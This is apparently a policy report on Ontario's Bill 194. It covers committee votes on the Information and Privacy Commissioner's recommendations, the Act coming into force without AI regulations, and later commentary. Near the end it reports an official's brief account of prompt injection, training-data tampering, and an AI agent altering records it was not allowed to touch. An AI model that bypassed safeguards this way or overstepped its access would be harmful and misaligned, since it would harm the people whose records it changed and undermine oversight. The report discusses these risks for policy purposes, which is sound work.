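On 14 November, McCarthy said the legislative framework "includes provisions for the commissioner to provide oversight and guidance" on implementing the regulations. EDSTA contains no such provisions and never mentions the Commissioner. Kosseim pointed this out later that morning when NDP member Kristyn Wong-Tam asked her about independent oversight.

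McCarthy's statement is easier to defend if the "framework" includes FIPPA and MFIPPA. The IPC can comment on government programs under its existing mandate, and it can oversee how public bodies handle personal information when they carry out the regulations, but it cannot check whether they have met EDSTA's other requirements. McCarthy described how the bill worked more accurately when he said that he would be accountable to the Assembly for the Act, and that this ensured "clear democratic oversight".

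### The vote on 21 November

At clause-by-clause consideration a week later, Glover moved recommendation 2 as the first amendment. According to the legislature's transcript, his version was almost identical to Kosseim's but opened with "For greater certainty". Drafters use this phrase when a provision confirms existing law, so it made the clause's modest effect even clearer.

Riddell said the government wanted to leave the bill as it was. Glover first argued for human rights protections, and Brian Saunderson objected that Glover was conflating two issues, since the Commissioner deals with information, not human rights. The objection was fair as applied to this amendment, which would not have extended her mandate to discrimination. Glover then returned to oversight, saying that without it the government would implement the bill "in the dark".

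Will Bouma, another Progressive Conservative, suggested that Kosseim resign, win a seat and become the minister. She would then have "elected oversight" instead of "bureaucratic oversight without accountability to the people of Ontario". Wong-Tam replied that the Commissioner is an officer of the House, like the Auditor General, and that the public benefits from her being separate from the government. Bouma accepted that such officers should investigate and report, but objected to giving them "powers, duties and functions". He cited the Integrity Commissioner as one who can only report.

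Bouma's principle is reasonable, but it is inconsistent with Schedule 2 of the bill he was defending, which let the same Commissioner issue binding orders to ministries. A minister's accountability to the Assembly also does little to help a family that has lost its place on a housing list, particularly if the minister's own rules caused the loss.

Riddell added that the IPC already had oversight capabilities "outlined in schedule 1" and that any further powers would impede the government's flexibility. He was wrong about the schedule. As Kosseim had told the committee the week before, the new powers were in Schedule 2 and concerned FIPPA. On flexibility, Glover replied that the Commissioner was not asking for new powers, only for her existing ones to apply to the bill's implementation. That reply resolves the concern, but in making it he also conceded that the amendment would have changed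 little. Earlier in the debate he had said it would give her the power to oversee the whole bill, which its wording did not do.

The debate contains the fullest public explanation of the refusal. Kosseim had told the committee that the ministry consulted her office extensively while developing the bill, and that it had explained why it left out some of her recommendations but not others. One reason it gave was that a proposal fell outside the bill's scope. She did not say whether that reason applied to recommendation 2.

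Glover asked for a recorded vote after the chair had put the amendment to a vote, and the clerk ruled that he was too late. The amendment failed, and the transcript does not show how each member voted. At Wong-Tam's request, the committee recorded the votes on all later amendments.

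## What did the enacted law keep, and what has been done under it since?

The Act kept the AI sections as the government introduced them in May 2024. On 21 November, during clause-by-clause consideration, the government amended two definitions in Schedule 1. Government members voted down every opposition amendment that reached a vote, including all those based on Kosseim's recommendations. The AI sections came into force in January 2025, but as of September 2026 the government had made no regulations under them, so public bodies did not yet have to do anything to comply.

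### The government's two amendments

The committee had 32 amendments to consider, two from the government and 30 from the NDP. Chris Glover, who moved the NDP amendments, withdrew one. The chair ruled two out of order, and the committee defeated the other 27, starting with the one on the Commissioner's powers. The Legislative Assembly of Ontario's transcript records most votes on Schedule 1 as six Progressive Conservatives against Glover.

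Both government amendments passed six to one. The first updated the minister's title, which had changed since May. The second excluded the Legislative Assembly from the definition of a public sector entity. Glover thought the Assembly should follow the same rules as everyone else. Brian Saunderson answered that the exclusion kept the legislative and executive branches separate. This is a reasonable argument, since cabinet could otherwise have made rules for the Assembly by regulation. Neither amendment came from Kosseim's submission.

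### A governance framework

Amendment 4, the NDP's broadest, would have required the minister to develop a "governance framework" for everyone acting under the Act, with ten required elements. Five closely followed Kosseim's purpose clause, and a sixth repeated Teresa Scassa's almost word for word. The other four would have required risk assessments before public bodies developed or deployed AI, storage of Ontario data in Ontario, procurement that supported Ontario creators, and protection of election data.

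The amendment also covered recommendations 3 and 4. Before anyone could make a regulation under the Act, the minister would have had to publish the proposed text, give the public time to comment and consider the comments. Whoever made the regulation would also have had to consult the IPC, though Kosseim had asked for that only where a regulation might affect access or privacy rights.

The NDP's amendment was weaker on the principles than the Commissioner's proposal. Her purpose clause would have put them directly into the Act, whereas the amendment required the minister to write a framework that reflected them and set no deadline.

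Brian Riddell, who gave the government's reasons for most of the day, said the framework was complicated, would reduce flexibility and largely duplicated existing frameworks, which he did not name. He was right about the complexity, because the framework included rules on procurement and election data that had little to do with what Kosseim had proposed. His complaint about duplication was weaker, at least for consultation, which no other section of the bill required.

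Glover told the committee that almost every witness had endorsed the amendment, but most had endorsed only the six AI principles, not a ten-part framework.

Most of the debate was about human rights. Glover argued that the bill needed its own protections because this government had already overridden the Human Rights Code through Bill 28 of 2022. Saunderson replied that governments can do this with the notwithstanding clause, which lets a legislature override certain Charter rights, and that the amendment would not change that. He was right that it would not have stopped a determined government, since a later statute could override EDSTA too. But witnesses the week before had made a better case for the protections, arguing that existing human rights law mostly works after the harm is done. The chair ended the debate after several points of order, and the amendment lost six to one.

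### Public information and complaints

Amendment 10 was one of two narrower amendments that would have added to the duties in section 5. It would have required public bodies to publish the results of any compliance assessment, along with information about their use of AI. Riddell objected that hackers could use detailed information to find weaknesses. Glover called that a valid argument but said it did not apply, because the amendment only required that people know when they are dealing with an AI system.

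That was a poor description of his own amendment. The bill already had a duty to inform the public about the use of AI, and the amendment added only the words about compliance assessments. Riddell's concern did apply to that addition, although regulations could have kept sensitive details out of what public bodies published.

Amendment 11 would have required every accountability framework to include a process for handling complaints about an AI system and rules for keeping records of them. In the housing example, once a regulation covered the city, a family that suspected the software had made a mistake could have used that process. Riddell called the amendment redundant because cabinet could already require these things by regulation. Cabinet does have that power, but it can also leave complaints out, which the amendment would have prevented.

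Both amendments lost by six votes to one.

### The list of prohibited uses

Amendment 12 was the NDP's version of recommendation 12. It listed seven prohibited uses and let cabinet add more. Some were close to Kosseim's examples from the EU AI Act, such as predictive policing based solely on profiling and scraping facial images from the internet for facial recognition.

Other items went much further. The amendment prohibited "automated decision making" without defining it or allowing exceptions, which might have stopped a ministry from using AI to approve routine licence renewals. Kosseim had asked only that people be able to choose a human decision-maker where appropriate. The amendment also prohibited classifying people by their social behaviour or personal traits, whether or not it led to unfair treatment. The EU ban she cited applies only where a score can lead to such treatment.

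Riddell called the list "over-restrictive" and said it could prevent beneficial uses of AI. He had a point about these two items. His claim that ethical guidelines and existing oversight were enough to prevent misuse is harder to accept, because the bill had no enforcement provision for AI.

The committee could not have fixed the drafting. Earlier that morning, Glover had asked whether he could change one of his other amendments, and the clerk told him that the House's order limiting debate ruled out new amendments after the deadline. Members therefore had to accept or reject the whole list. The government had had Kosseim's examples since June and could have filed a shorter list of its own before the deadline, but it did not.

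Glover told the government members that a vote against the amendment was a vote for facial scraping and behavioural manipulation. This overstated the stakes, because the prohibitions would have applied only to "a public sector entity to which this section applies" and so would have bound nobody until cabinet prescribed the entities and circumstances. The amendment lost six votes to one.

Nobody proposed changes to sections 6 to 8. None of the amendments would have required cabinet to make regulations on AI or given it a deadline, and Kosseim had not asked for either.

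### Whistleblowers and the preamble

Amendment 16 closely followed Kosseim's proposal to protect whistleblowers. Riddell said other laws, such as the Public Service of Ontario Act, already protected them. But that act covers people who work for ministries and provincial agencies, so it would not help a city employee who reported untested housing software.

The NDP's remaining amendments to Schedule 1 dealt with cyber security and children's technology. Two would have required the minister to consult the IPC before issuing directives. Riddell said the government already consulted the IPC regularly and would continue to, and that a legal duty to consult could delay the response to a cyber attack. He opposed requiring the government to publish every directive because some might reveal security details, and said it was free to publish those that would not.

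The last amendment, number 32, would have replaced the bill's preamble with one that recognized the importance of privacy and human rights in the context of AI and stated that public sector AI should be valid, reliable and safe. Under the Assembly's rules, a committee can make a substantive change to a preamble after second reading only if other amendments to the bill make the change necessary. The members had rejected all the amendments on human rights, so the chair ruled this one out of order without a vote.

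The loss was probably small, because a preamble creates no duties and Glover's version would have dropped the existing reference to independent oversight. The preamble also belongs to Bill 194 as a whole, and the Government of Ontario's consolidated text of EDSTA has no preamble.

Before the final vote, Saunderson and Glover disagreed about what Charles Finlay, the cyber security expert, had told them the week before. Saunderson said Finlay had opposed putting human rights principles in the statute, while Glover said he had supported the AI principles, and each was recalling part of his testimony.

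### What became of the nine recommendations

The table compares the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's general and AI recommendations with the Act.

| Recommendation | What the Act contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose clause | No purpose clause | Absent |
| 2. Acknowledge the IPC's existing powers | No mention of the IPC, though other statutes prevail in a conflict (s. 14) | Absent |
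| 3. Consult the public before adopting regulations | No duty to consult | Absent |
| 4. Consult the IPC on regulations and directives that may affect access or privacy | No duty to consult | Absent |
| 5. Publish the minister's directives | Directives remain exempt from the usual publication rules (ss. 4(3) and 11(3)) | Absent |
| 6. Protect whistleblowers | No protection under EDSTA | Absent |
| 10. Six AI principles | Duties on public information, accountability, risk and human oversight (ss. 5 and 6), but no general principles | Transparency and accountability left to regulation; no express requirement for the rest |
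| 11. Risk-based framework | Prescribed bodies must take prescribed steps to manage risk (s. 5(4)) | Left to regulation |
| 12. List of prohibited uses | Cabinet may prohibit uses (ss. 5(6) and 7(g)) | Left to regulation |

The Act adopted none of the nine. The provisions that overlap with recommendations 10 to 12 were all in the bill before Kosseim filed her submission, so they were not a response to it. The ministry consulted her office while developing the bill, so the office's earlier advice may have influenced them, but the committee transcripts do not show which provisions, if any, resulted from that advice.

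### In force, without AI regulations

The Government of Ontario's *Order in Council 361/2025* (2025) brought sections 1 to 16 of EDSTA, including all the AI sections, into force on 29 January 2025. The government therefore has full power to regulate public bodies' use of AI without another vote of the Legislature.

The government has used the Act for other subjects. Around the end of 2025 it released draft regulations for public comment, and the IPC planned to respond in the new year, according to Law Times' *IPC says it expects steady government progress in implementing recommendations*. The Government of Ontario used its *Digital Ontario* page to ask for feedback on rules about cyber security and children's data. So it consulted the public on its first regulations under the Act, as McCarthy had promised, although the Act did not require it to.

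Ontario made both regulations on 12 March 2026 and filed them on 23 March, almost fourteen months after the Act came into force. They took effect on 1 July. *New Public Sector Cybersecurity Governance & Student Digital Information Transparency Obligations* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Hicks Morley, pointed out that there was still no regulation on AI.

The two regulations contain much of the kind of detail that the AI sections lack, though neither covers cities. The cyber security regulation covers school boards, universities, colleges, children's aid societies and many hospitals. Each must assess its cyber security every two years and report critical incidents to the ministry within 72 hours of confirming them. Kosseim had proposed that the minister send her office copies of the reports when a significant incident may involve personal information, but the committee rejected this.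 The other regulation requires school boards to notify parents or students when they share a student's personal digital information with an outside software provider.

There is no sign that the government has published a draft regulation on AI or begun consulting on one. In July 2026, the Government of Ontario's web page on the Act listed only the two regulations. The OECD added the Act to its database of AI policies on 9 September 2026. The entry lists the Act as active and binding, but describes its benefits as expected "over time, and if regulations are approved". "Binding" is accurate for cyber security and school boards' data, but for AI it describes only the Act's legal form.

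### What the Commissioner's office has said since

Kosseim kept criticizing the bill after it passed. In early December 2024 she called it "arguably the most consequential bill of the current legislative session", as Singh reported, and said its lack of transparency and explicit independent oversight should concern Ontarians.

The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario submitted her next annual report, *From Vision to Impact* (2025), to the Speaker on 12 June 2025. By then she was asking the government for regulations to fill the gaps that Bill 194 had left. Lexpert's *Ontario privacy commissioner asks province to fill legislative gaps* lists safeguards on public sector AI and independent oversight of it among her requests. This was a practical change of approach, since the Legislature had just declined to put either in the Act. Regulations could supply most of the safeguards, but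 they probably could not give her office power to enforce them, because section 7 lets cabinet govern how public bodies use AI and does not mention outside regulators.

In April 2026, the IPC's Christopher Parsons told a cyber security conference that the office was still concerned that EDSTA was "no more than an empty shell". *Ontario's AI Law is an 'empty shell', privacy watchdog warns* (Urosevic, 2026) reports that he also called the Act timely and a "highly laudable effort". He objected that the key protections had to come from regulations or standards, and that until these existed, it was unclear how the law would apply to misuse of AI.

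Parsons's phrase was accurate for the AI sections but too harsh for the Act as a whole, because the government had filed the other two regulations three weeks earlier.

He also described three risks that rules on AI would have to address. One was prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the material an AI system reads to make it bypass its safeguards or reveal information. Another was tampering with the data used to train a model. The third was giving too much autonomy to AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. An agent with access to a benefits database, for example, might change records it was not supposed to touch. The minister could set technical standards on all three under section 8, and cabinet could specify under section 6 how a person must oversee such an agent.

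The IPC's 2025 annual report highlighted the new privacy powers that Bill 194 added to FIPPA. According to Lexpert's *Ontario privacy commissioner highlights FIPPA, MFIPPA reforms in 2025 annual report*, the office's plans for the coming year mostly involve interpreting the amended privacy laws and helping institutions follow them.

### What public bodies have to go on in the meantime

Ontario's ministries and provincial agencies do have rules on AI, but these come from the province's Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Directive rather than the enacted law. The directive sets requirements and principles for transparent, responsible and accountable use. The conference reading list *Bridging the Gap Ethical AI Oversight* gives 7 January 2026 as the date of the directive's latest update. The directive is an instruction from the government to its own organizations, and the government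 can change it without going to the Legislature.

The directive does not bind cities, school boards, universities or hospitals. The government suggests that other organizations use the directive's principles to write their own policies. A ministry that used software to rank people for housing support would have to follow the directive, but a city using the same software would not.

The Commissioner is the other main source of guidance. On 21 January 2026, her office and the Ontario Human Rights Commission published their Principles for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence. Lerners' *AI Governance Reimagined* (2026) describes them as expectations for how public institutions should design, deploy, govern and retire AI systems. They closely resemble the principles Kosseim had asked the committee to put in the Act. They are addressed to the institutions that use AI, whereas the 2023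 joint statement mainly urged the government to make rules.

The principles are not binding, but Shadow AI Watch, a website on AI governance, reports that both bodies will base their assessments of organizations on them. It also reports that several law firms advise clients to treat them as requirements in practice. That advice is sensible for an institution whose AI uses personal information, because the IPC can investigate the institution and recommend AI safeguards, as it did at McMaster.

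Parsons also suggested that public bodies remove identifying details from data before using it to train a model, or use synthetic data where they can. Their contracts should state whether a vendor may train its products on personal information, and public bodies should assess a system's effects on privacy and its wider impact before using it.
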